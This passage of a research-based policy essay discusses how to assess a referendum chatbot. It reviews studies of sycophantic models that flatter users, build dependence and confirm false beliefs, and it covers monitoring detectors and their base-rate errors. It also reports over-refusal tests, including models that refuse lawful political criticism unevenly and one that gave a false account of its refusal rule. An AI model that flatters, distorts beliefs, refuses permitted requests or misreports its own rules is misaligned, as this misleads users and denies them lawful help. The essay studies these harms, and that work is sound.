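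A knowledge standard is easiest to defend when the answer is in a public document. Both campaigns can check whether a chatbot gives the right date for the vote or quotes the clause on new buildings correctly. The standard becomes harder to defend as the facts become more disputed. If officials wrote a quiz that counted "rent caps shrink the housing supply" as false, a chatbot could pass only by teaching the government's view of the economics. An election authority could avoid this by limiting the quiz to the text of the measure and the rules of the vote, but it would then learn very little about the arguments voters hear.

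## Tracking effects on public reasoning after release

Most tests of a chatbot end after a single conversation, but a voter may use the same chatbot for a year before a rent referendum. Over that year, the voter may stop visiting news sites, get used to hearing that their opinions are sensible, and settle on the same few arguments as everyone else. These effects could occur even if the operator is honest and each answer is fair, so an assessor has to look for them in ordinary use.

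The table lists five such effects and, for each, something an assessor could count without having to decide who is right about rents.

| Effect | What to count | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated use | How far voters' views move over several months | Voters who stay off the chatbot |
| Reliance | How often voters check an answer elsewhere before acting on it | The same voters a few months earlier |
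| Flattery | The share of the chatbot's arguments that support what the user already thinks | The same question from a user who leans the other way |
| Narrower sources | How many publishers the chatbot cites in 1,000 answers | A search engine's results for the same questions |
| Similar opinions | How many different reasons voters give for their view | Voters who stay off the chatbot |

To get a fair comparison group, the assessor could take a group of voters who regularly use the chatbot and pay a random half of them to stop for two months.

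Repeated use does not necessarily change opinions much. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion barely moved participants' views. People's perceptions of the chatbot itself may change faster. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some used a model that had access to their earlier conversations or their answers to a personal survey, but repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the model seemed more than this personalisation did. Because everyone in the study talked to a model, it can't separate the effect of using the model from the effect of answering questions about it for five days.

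### Flattery and its effect on judgment

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only cases in which the forum had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

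In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a less flattering model. Those who used the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other group did, were about 10% less willing to make amends, and trusted the model more. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether the flattering model was worse than none at all. Its findings about personal conflicts also may not apply to how people reason about public questions, such as how to vote in a referendum.

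*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed four political topics. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made their views more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. An assessor who only asked voters whether a chatbot was fair would therefore rate agreeable chatbots highest.

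However, the researchers had made those chatbots agreeable on purpose. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) notes that standard models had no effect on attitudes in that earlier study. Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the best reason to doubt that ordinary flattery drives people apart. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then some of them, chosen at random, discussed the decision with a chatbot.

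The chatbot flattered users, offering 63% more arguments for the side they leaned toward than against it. Yet users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had decided alone. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart. A more flattering version brought people together less, but it did not leave them further apart than having no chatbot.

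Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts that come with it. This explanation fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than others did. But it is hard to reconcile with the finding that people considered agreeable chatbots unbiased, because people can't discount a bias they haven't noticed. Perhaps people discount praise for a decision about money more readily than praise for their politics. Until someone tests this, assessors should report how much a chatbot flatters separately from how the flattery affects people.

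Whether flattery will increase is also uncertain. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend. Users also found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. But in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot on a personal problem, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Both results could be right if users like roughly the amount of flattery they get now and would tire of more.

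### Reliance that builds up over weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the most useful trial of how flattery affects people over time. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks.

By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. But they spent no less time with other people, and the researchers found no effect on intellectual humility, the willingness to admit one might be wrong.

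These effects are small, even though the setting favoured finding them because the conversations concerned questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that people who confide in a flattering chatbot will stop hearing the objections from friends that would otherwise correct them. The same could happen in politics if a voter talks to a chatbot about rents instead of arguing with a sister, but the trial did not test this.

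In an earlier and longer trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who used it more were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks. The chatbot might have helped, but the trial had no group without one, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could also explain the drop.

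Both trials measured emotional and social dependence. An assessor of public reasoning would care more about whether people still check what a chatbot tells them. To test this, a researcher could give regular users a summary of the rent measure with an obvious mistake in it, such as a date that has already passed, and record how many open the official text. If 60% do so in January and 40% in September, people have become less careful, whichever way they plan to vote. The researcher would have to correct the mistake right afterwards.

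### Fewer sources and more similar opinions

A chatbot can narrow what people read by citing the same few publishers in every answer, or by drawing on a wide range of sources but choosing only the material that suits the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines the second case mathematically. In its model, even a perfectly rational person who has a theory and receives only examples that fit it grows more certain without learning much. For instance, a tenant who asks where rent caps have worked might get five true success stories and no failures.

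Counting publishers would not reveal this, since the five stories could come from five newspapers. The assessor should also ask the same question twice, once as a supporter of the cap and once as an opponent, and count the sources that appear in both answers.

The evidence on whether people's opinions are becoming more alike is mixed. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of "monocultures" in which everyone gathers information and frames problems in the same way, but the warning rests on argument, not measurement. Yang and colleagues conclude in their review that feedback between people and AI systems already makes ideas more uniform and may also split the public into separate camps.

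In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to be neutral pulled the more extreme opinions in a group towards the middle. But the groups were simulated, and language models may portray people as more consistent than they are. Conlon and Schwardmann studied real people, whose choices did move closer together. Hewitt and colleagues, however, found that conversations about policy left people's opinions at least as spread out as before.

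If opinions do converge, that isn't necessarily harmful. If voters disagree less about whether the rent cap covers new buildings because more of them know what the measure says, public reasoning has improved. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding on accuracy suggests that some convergence is of this kind. It would be more worrying if people converged on questions of value, or gave the same reasons in the same words. Fisher and colleagues argued that moderate positions aren't politically neutral, so a pull towards the middle isn't neutral either.

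The assessor could therefore ask voters to explain their view in their own words and count how often each reason appears. If the five most common reasons made up half of all answers one year and 80% the next, voters' reasoning would have become more uniform, even if the split between Yes and No had not changed. The campaigns could have caused this by repeating their slogans, so the assessor would still need to compare chatbot users with the group that stayed off chatbots.

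### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Trials measure how chatbots affect people who agreed to take part, in conversations that researchers arranged. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use in *Who's in Charge?*, analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025.

They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as moving a person towards false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from none to severe.

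Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Claude typically confirmed what the user already believed, for example that relatives and government agencies were stalking them, and rarely made things up. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

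Milder cases were more common, and their frequency varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% of those about society and culture and under 1% of those about software development.

The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

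Among more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. That may reflect a change in Claude, but the people who give ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to others. They rated conversations much less favorably when they had acted on the advice and regretted it.

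Some of these measures would work better for the rent cap than others. A chatbot that decides for a voter how to vote takes over that person's judgment whether it picks Yes or No. In their own example, a plan to clear a forest, Sharma and colleagues allow that the assistant could mislead the user in either direction. But they also count a model that "validates questionable beliefs" as causing moderate distortion, and supporters and opponents of the cap would disagree about which beliefs are questionable. A political version of the study should count only false statements about the text of the measure and the rules of the vote.

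The study also counted only harms, although Sharma and colleagues expect AI assistants to empower people greatly in many cases. A search for harm alone will find thousands of examples in so many conversations. An assessor could run the same analysis for benefits, such as conversations in which the chatbot corrected a mistake about the measure or a voter thanked it for an argument they hadn't considered.

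### Why most flagged conversations are innocent

When an assessor is looking for something rare, most of what even a good detector flags will be false positives. Suppose voters have 1,000,000 conversations with the ballot chatbot in a month, and it manipulates them in 1,000. A detector that catches 90% of the manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will flag 900 manipulative conversations and 9,990 honest ones.

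| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags 10,890 conversations, but only about 8% of them are manipulative. A headline reporting 10,890 cases of manipulation would overstate the total by a factor of almost 11.

If the assessor knows the detector's error rates, they can calculate the true rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of conversations flagged, then dividing the result by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that is (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, which matches the correct count of 1,000 conversations.

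Suppose the detector flags 11,780 conversations the following month. That is only 8% more than the month before, but the same calculation gives a true rate of 0.2%, which means manipulation has doubled.

But the correction works only if the error rates stay the same. If the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because voters argue more heatedly as the vote approaches, it would add about 1,000 flags. That is more than the doubling of manipulation added, and the assessor would mistakenly report a surge in manipulation.

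People therefore have to check a random sample of the flagged conversations every month. If they read 1,000 of them and find 83 that are manipulative, the assessor can estimate that the detector caught between about 700 and 1,100 real cases, which is precise enough to notice a doubling. Checking what the detector missed is much harder, because only about one in 10,000 unflagged conversations is manipulative.

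The detector can also be less accurate on one side of the debate. Suppose half the conversations concern arguments for Yes and half arguments for No, with 500 manipulative ones in each half. If the false-alarm rate is 0.5% for Yes and 1.5% for No, the detector will flag about 2,900 Yes conversations and 7,900 No conversations. The No side will look almost three times as manipulative even though both sides have the same number of manipulative conversations, so the assessor has to measure the error rates for each side separately.

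A flag is therefore a poor reason to restrict any single conversation. If the operator ended every conversation the detector flagged, about eleven of every twelve voters it cut off would have been having an honest discussion. Those discussions would disproportionately involve blunt or emotional argument, which a detector is most likely to mistake for manipulation. A company might reasonably accept that many false alarms if the detector screened for bomb-making instructions and a person reviewed each case. They are much harder to justify when they keep voters from finishing their questions about a ballot measure.

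Sharma and colleagues were looking for something even rarer than the manipulation in this example. On a test set, more than 95% of their model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. A model could agree this closely and still often rate moderate cases as severe, which would inflate a figure as small as 0.076%. Their tool for finding users who treated Claude as a master also mistakenly picked up users who made Claude call *them* master, and these were the second-largest group among the 539 conversations the team examined. Sharma and colleagues sensibly present their results as a broad picture rather than precise rates.

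### What outside researchers can ask for

Anthropic studied its own product, and nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis without its help. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, writes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that anyone can collect public posts from a social network, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Outsiders have to ask users to donate their conversations, which is slow and difficult.

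Companies sometimes give researchers access voluntarily, but they can withdraw it. Belli lists several cases: in 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising, in 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data for academics, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers in the EU a legal right to data from online services. Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data. Their research must help to detect and understand the systemic risks in Article 34 or to judge whether the service's safeguards are adequate. Article 40(12) also covers researchers without this vetting, including those at non-profit organisations, but only for data already publicly accessible on the service.

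AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that studies automated systems, is already using Article 40(4) to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the group wants to know whether the summaries undermine media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. Google is well placed to supply the relevant figures, such as how often people open a news article with and without a summary on the page.

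A fall in clicks would be bad for publishers, but it wouldn't prove that readers encounter fewer viewpoints, because someone who used to open one article may now read a summary of five. AlgorithmWatch would also need to know which outlets the summaries cite and whether they cite the same ones each time.

Researchers will be able to make similar requests about ChatGPT once its duties as a very large search engine begin in January 2027. For a referendum on rents, they could usefully ask OpenAI for:

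- the number of users in the country who asked about the measure each week;
- the publishers that ChatGPT cited in its answers, and how often users opened the links;
- the results of any tests of flattery that OpenAI ran before and after it updated the model, along with users' ratings;
- the number of conversations that OpenAI's own detectors flagged, with the error rates for each side.

All of these are totals or test results, so OpenAI could supply them without sharing anyone's conversations. OpenAI might still object that some requests concern answers given without a web search, which the Act may not cover. But the vague phrase "civic discourse" helps researchers, because it leaves them free to study effects that nobody has defined yet.

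Article 40(12) will probably be less useful for ChatGPT than for social networks, because little of what happens on ChatGPT is public. It should cover the archive of advertisements that OpenAI will have to publish. Researchers can also ask the chatbot their own questions and compare the answers, but this doesn't show what answers voters get.

### The cost of watching political conversations

Monitoring can itself do some of the harm that an assessment is supposed to prevent. Belli points out that social networks have to guess people's interests from their behaviour, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses and their secrets. People also tell chatbots about their politics. A tenant might admit to a chatbot that they plan to vote for a rent cap although their employer is campaigning against it. If the tenant believed an official might read the conversation, they might not start it.

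Monitoring conversations with chatbots could discourage people from asking questions, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The size of this effect is uncertain, but it would probably not be the same for everyone. People with unpopular opinions have the most to lose from exposure, so they are the most likely to stop asking. Monitoring would then discourage one side of a debate more than the other, even if the rules were the same for both. It would also bias the data, because the assessor would see only conversations that people didn't mind sharing.

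Aggregation is the most practical way to protect users' privacy. Sharma and colleagues used a tool called Clio, in which a language model reads the conversations and researchers see only statistics and summaries covering large groups of similar conversations. They report that nobody viewed user data without permission. The summaries contain illustrative phrases but no long quotations. This is much better than having staff read transcripts, but software still examines every conversation, and a summary of a small group can identify someone. For example, the phrase "a landlord who opposes the cap" would identify the landlord in a village that has only one.

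Protecting privacy also makes the results less accurate. Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow the same person from one conversation to the next, so they couldn't see reliance develop, and they found that the summaries did not always match the conversations. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to look for a trend in conversations that users had rated. An assessor should accept these limitations and report them with the results, because the alternative is a permanent record of what each citizen asked about politics.

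The other main protection is to ask users for permission. An assessor could invite a random sample of users to share their conversations about the measure, let them remove anything they like, and delete the rest after the analysis. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues similarly told participants the purpose of their five-day study when it ended and let them have their data permanently removed.

People who donate their conversations will differ from other users, and donations work badly for studying rare events. If one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, 5,000 donated conversations will contain about five such cases, too few to show a trend. But 1,000 donated conversations are enough to estimate how many contain flattery to within about three percentage points, or to find out which newspapers the chatbot relies on. An assessor could therefore use donated conversations to study flattery and sources,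 and reserve automatic scanning for manipulation, with the company releasing only the totals from the scans.

Whatever the method, the government holding the referendum should never receive the conversations. EU data-protection law treats political opinions as especially sensitive, and a government that supports the rent cap has an interest in knowing who opposes it. A university or an independent auditor could check the detector against a sample of conversations from people who consented, and give the authority only the corrected totals for each side.

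## Choosing safeguards that do not depend on viewpoint

Suppose the corrected totals show that the ballot chatbot is pushing voters towards No. The authority then has to choose a safeguard, and almost any option will also affect honest chatbots. The options are easier to compare by what triggers them, because the trigger determines what somebody has to judge before the safeguard applies.

| Trigger | Safeguard for the ballot chatbot | What someone has to decide | Burden on lawful speech |
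|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Tell voters that it is an AI, who pays for it and which side it has instructions to favour | Whether the operator told them | Light, because the operator can keep arguing |
| Behaviour | Limit the automated accounts that repeat its claims, or the personal data it uses | Whether an account is automated, or what data the operator used | Light to moderate, because identity checks can expose anonymous speakers |
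| Technique | Train the model not to threaten voters or invent facts | Whether a reply uses a listed technique | Light for a short list, heavy for a vague one |
| Accuracy | Show sources and correct false statements | Whether a claim is true or a source is good enough | Light for the text of the measure, heavy for disputed economics |
| Subject | Refuse to discuss the measure | Whether a question is about the measure | Heavy, because honest answers disappear too |
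| Viewpoint | Refuse to argue for No | Which side an answer takes | Heaviest, because only one side loses |

The safeguards require increasingly difficult judgments from the top of the table down to accuracy. Refusing to discuss a subject requires little judgment, but it removes more lawful speech than any safeguard above it. Only a viewpoint safeguard openly favors one side, though a badly worded rule on technique or accuracy can have the same effect.

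### Disclosing the machine or its instructions

The European Union has started by regulating concealment. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system such as a chatbot. It also requires labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. Providers must also mark their systems' output as AI-generated. The grace period for marking ended on 2 December for systems already on the market in August, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

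The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities will interpret the duties, and another firm, Ropes & Gray, warns that they may interpret them differently. A company can reduce that uncertainty by signing a voluntary code on labelling that the European Commission finalised in June. This code is separate from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

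These duties would hardly affect the ballot chatbot. Its users already know they are talking to an AI, and Article 50 does not require the operator to reveal the chatbot's instructions. The duty to label text also exempts text that a person reviews before publication, according to Usercentrics, which sells compliance software. The exemption makes sense for a newspaper that uses AI to tidy up an article, but a No campaign could have a model write a thousand different leaflets and avoid the label by paying an editor to review them.

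Labeling a message as AI-written may not make it less persuasive, even when everyone sees the label. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

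Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI. In another, people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things, since someone can think poorly of a machine and still accept its argument.

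Disclosing the instructions looks more promising. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people a chatbot's persuasive instructions cut its effect by slightly more than half. Suppose 13% of voters ask the ballot chatbot about the measure, and its hidden line shifts them by 3.8 points. The line then moves about 0.5% of all votes, twice the limit for the top tier. A notice that worked as well as the one in the experiment would reduce this to about 0.24%, just under the limit. But a notice may be less effective in practice, because voters in a hurry may skip what the experiment's paid participants read.

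A notice is better judged by how many users can say afterwards which side the chatbot was told to favour than by how much it reduces persuasion. If only one in ten can, the operator should move the notice from the terms of service into the answer. A notice that leaves persuasion unchanged may still have worked. If voters know that the operator favours No and still find its case convincing, the operator is no longer deceiving them.

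### Limits on accounts, data and technique

A platform can limit automated accounts by capping how often they post, or by requiring each one to be linked to a real person. This would make it harder for a thousand fake accounts to repeat the ballot chatbot's claims, whichever side they supported. It would not affect voters' conversations with the chatbot, because voters choose to start those. It could also silence useful bots, such as one that posts registration deadlines, and an identity requirement might deter a tenant who wants to criticise a landlord anonymously. Exempting bots that identify themselves would protect the useful bots but not the tenant.

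Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring messages to the reader added very little to a model's persuasive effect, so a ban on tailoring would leave nearly all of that effect in place. Privacy is therefore a better reason than persuasion to limit personal data. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* cites experiments in which disclosing AI authorship made very little difference once messages matched the reader's personality. If that result holds up, limiting personal data could also make AI labels more useful.

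A developer can train a model not to manipulate by having an AI judge score its replies and rewarding those without threats, invented facts or other listed techniques. This training might barely change the model's effect on votes, because Gemini 3 Pro was not reliably more persuasive on policy when researchers told it to manipulate. It would still be worthwhile, because threatening a voter wrongs them even if they ignore the threat.

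Training can also pass the judge's political bias on to the model. If the judge is biased on rent caps, for example, the model will learn to avoid one side's arguments. The developer should test the judge on matched pairs of messages before training with it, and check afterwards that the model still argues both sides equally well.

### Showing sources and correcting errors

A chatbot that shows its sources usually searches the web or a fixed set of documents, writes an answer from what it finds, and links each claim to a page. Software can then check whether the page supports the claim. For claims about the rent cap, the obvious source is the text of the measure.

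Citing sources could make a chatbot more persuasive, because an emphasis on facts persuaded people most in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, even though it made models less accurate. Links make inaccurate claims easier to catch only for people who open them. Voters may see little reason to open them, since *AI out-persuades expert humans* found that people barely noticed when a conversation contained more falsehoods. Links also don't stop a chatbot from citing only accurate sources that favor one side.

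An authority could test the safeguard on people who cannot vote on the measure. It would insert an invented clause into the chatbot's answers, give half the participants a link to the official text, and count how many in each group noticed the invented clause before the researchers corrected it. If 40% noticed without the link and 50% with it, a test with 400 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

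A rule requiring a chatbot to show where a claim came from is neutral unless the state also decides which sources count as authoritative. The housing ministry's forecast would then outrank the landlords' association's. For the same reason, an election office should correct only mistakes about the text of the measure and the rules of the vote.

### Counting refusals of lawful requests

A test for manipulation also needs to measure over-restriction, the share of lawful requests that the chatbot refuses, dodges or answers with the opposite of what the user wanted. If the test counted only harmful answers, the easiest way for a company to get a perfect score would be to make its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

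The refusal rate should also be reported separately for each side. Suppose a tester sends the ballot chatbot 200 different lawful requests from Yes supporters, such as for help with a letter to a newspaper, and 200 matching ones from No supporters. The chatbot refuses 10 of the first and 30 of the second. It refuses No supporters three times as often, even though its overall refusal rate of 10% may look tolerable. If the chatbot treated both sides alike, a gap that large would appear in only about one test in a thousand.

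For *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023), The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt, asked chatbots for the main arguments behind controversial but lawful statements. Most chatbots refused more than 40% of these requests. They were often willing to argue one side of a question but not the other.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) put 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models and found that refusals had become much rarer. xAI's Grok 4 answered most openly, while Alibaba's Qwen3 systematically refused. Most models were more willing to set out an argument in the abstract than to write it as a social media post. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies*, which summarises the results, also reports some "soft moderation", in which a model answers with arguments against the position the user asked it to defend. A tester who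 counted only outright refusals would miss this.

With 64 prompts per model, these tests are better at finding a model that refuses a lot than at comparing two that rarely refuse. They also can't rule out problems on topics they omit. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found Meta's Llama 4 among the most open models, but one version of it did badly in a test about criticism of national leaders.

### Criticising some leaders and not others

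That test came from the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Meta created the Board and funds it through a trust. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), the Board examined ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

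For each place, the Board picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government as a whole. It made seven requests about each target and repeated every request five times. Two requests asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked the model to justify or joke about violence. The Board sent all the requests in English from Australia in March 2026 and received 13,524 usable responses. It counted a flyer that was positive or neutral about its target as a refusal. An AI classifier sorted the responses, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

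The models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. The average hides large differences:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
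| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but at similar rates for both groups, while Llama 4 Maverick refused only for the restrictive group. If a company reported only an overall refusal rate, Llama would look better than GPT-5.2, even though Llama's refusals depended far more on whom the user wanted to criticise.

The Board's statistical model gives an odds ratio of 8.6, compared with about 3.2 from the raw percentages. The Board's figure is higher because it accounts for some models refusing much more than others. Its plausible range is 2.8 to 27, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

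Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against each of Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince and Thailand's king, but wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. When it refused to write a flyer about Turkey's president, its refusal included the claim that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". The Board warns that a model's explanations of its refusals are unreliable, and this example shows why testers should compare what models do instead of asking them for their policy.

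Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of governments and refused more than 90% of the requests involving violence. When they gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to find no good reason to protest against the restrictive ones. Concern for the user's safety may explain part of the finding about protest. Of the 232 responses that found no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, 57% came with reasoning that mentioned risk.

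Safety may also explain some of the refused flyers. The request began by mentioning a protest in, for example, Thailand, and did not mention Australia. A model could reasonably infer that the user was in Thailand, where handing out the flyer might lead to prison. The limericks are a cleaner test because the request for them mentioned no protest, and models generally refused them less often. But if safety is the concern, a model could write the flyer and warn the user about the law, which would leave the decision to the person taking the risk.

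Local law can't be the whole explanation either. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The Board could not determine the causes. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Nicolas Suzor writes that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

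Training data is another possible cause. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a separate study in *Nature* found Chinese state media in a public training dataset. The researchers then trained an older Llama model on 6,400 state-scripted news items, and the new version gave the more Beijing-friendly answer nearly 80% of the time. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) quotes Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Esade Business School, who suggests that developers avoid counting thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices. A developer could apply that rule to any repeated text without judging what it says.

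Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond, according to Osmonbekov. The Board cannot compel the companies to answer and has no formal way to influence their policies, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026). The results come from particular versions of the underlying models, with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so the companies' own chatbots may behave differently.

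### Company choices and official pressure

The three-part test binds states, so a company may bar its chatbot from discussing elections. But Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues use the test as a standard for company policies, and their results show that companies write their rules loosely. All eight companies except xAI restricted disinformation. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral AI gave some definition of it, while Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI gave none. None of the seven fully explained which harm the restriction was meant to prevent.

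A vague company rule makes it hard for users to know what they can ask. It also makes it easier for officials to pressure the company, because the company can give in to a demand and describe the result as ordinary enforcement of its own policy.

It can be hard to tell whether a company withdrew a model by choice or under political pressure, as the case of Google's Gemma shows. After Gemma invented defamatory stories about Senator Marsha Blackburn and a conservative activist, Blackburn told a Google executive at a Senate hearing to "shut it down". Google disabled consumer access the next day, according to RealClearBooks' *Chatbots Deserve Free Speech Rights, Too* (2025). Google had good reason to withdraw a product that defamed people, so the timing doesn't prove that it gave in to Blackburn. But users lost Gemma's lawful answers along with the defamatory ones, and no court reviewed whether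 a narrower fix would have worked.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, went further in July 2026, when it proposed a policy under which a company that distorts its model's output for undisclosed "ideological objectives" could be deceiving consumers. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the proposal targets steering that users did not request and would not reasonably expect. A company could avoid liability with an honest disclosure that is prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect.

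This part of the proposal guards against concealment and would suit the ballot chatbot well. But the proposal also requires someone to decide which answers are distorted and which aims are ideological. Its example is a developer that secretly alters facts to correct "historical injustices". Reuters reported that companies could also be at risk if they train chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). An official with different politics could find distortion in the opposite direction.

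In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) adds that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, whereas the Oversight Board had data. Both criticisms are fair, but neither is an argument against a narrower rule that applies only when an operator told its chatbot to favour one side of a vote and hid this from users.

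The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies publish and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, and tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer. This would help expose official pressure. If companies recorded each request, its date and what they changed afterwards, users could more easily prove a link between government pressure and a company's decision, which the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* failed to do. The record should include phone calls and remarks at hearings, because an official who wants to avoid scrutiny is unlikely to put a demand in writing.

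### Three safeguards for the rent referendum

Suppose the state holding the referendum considers three rules, each of which must meet the three-part test of legality, legitimate aim and necessity.

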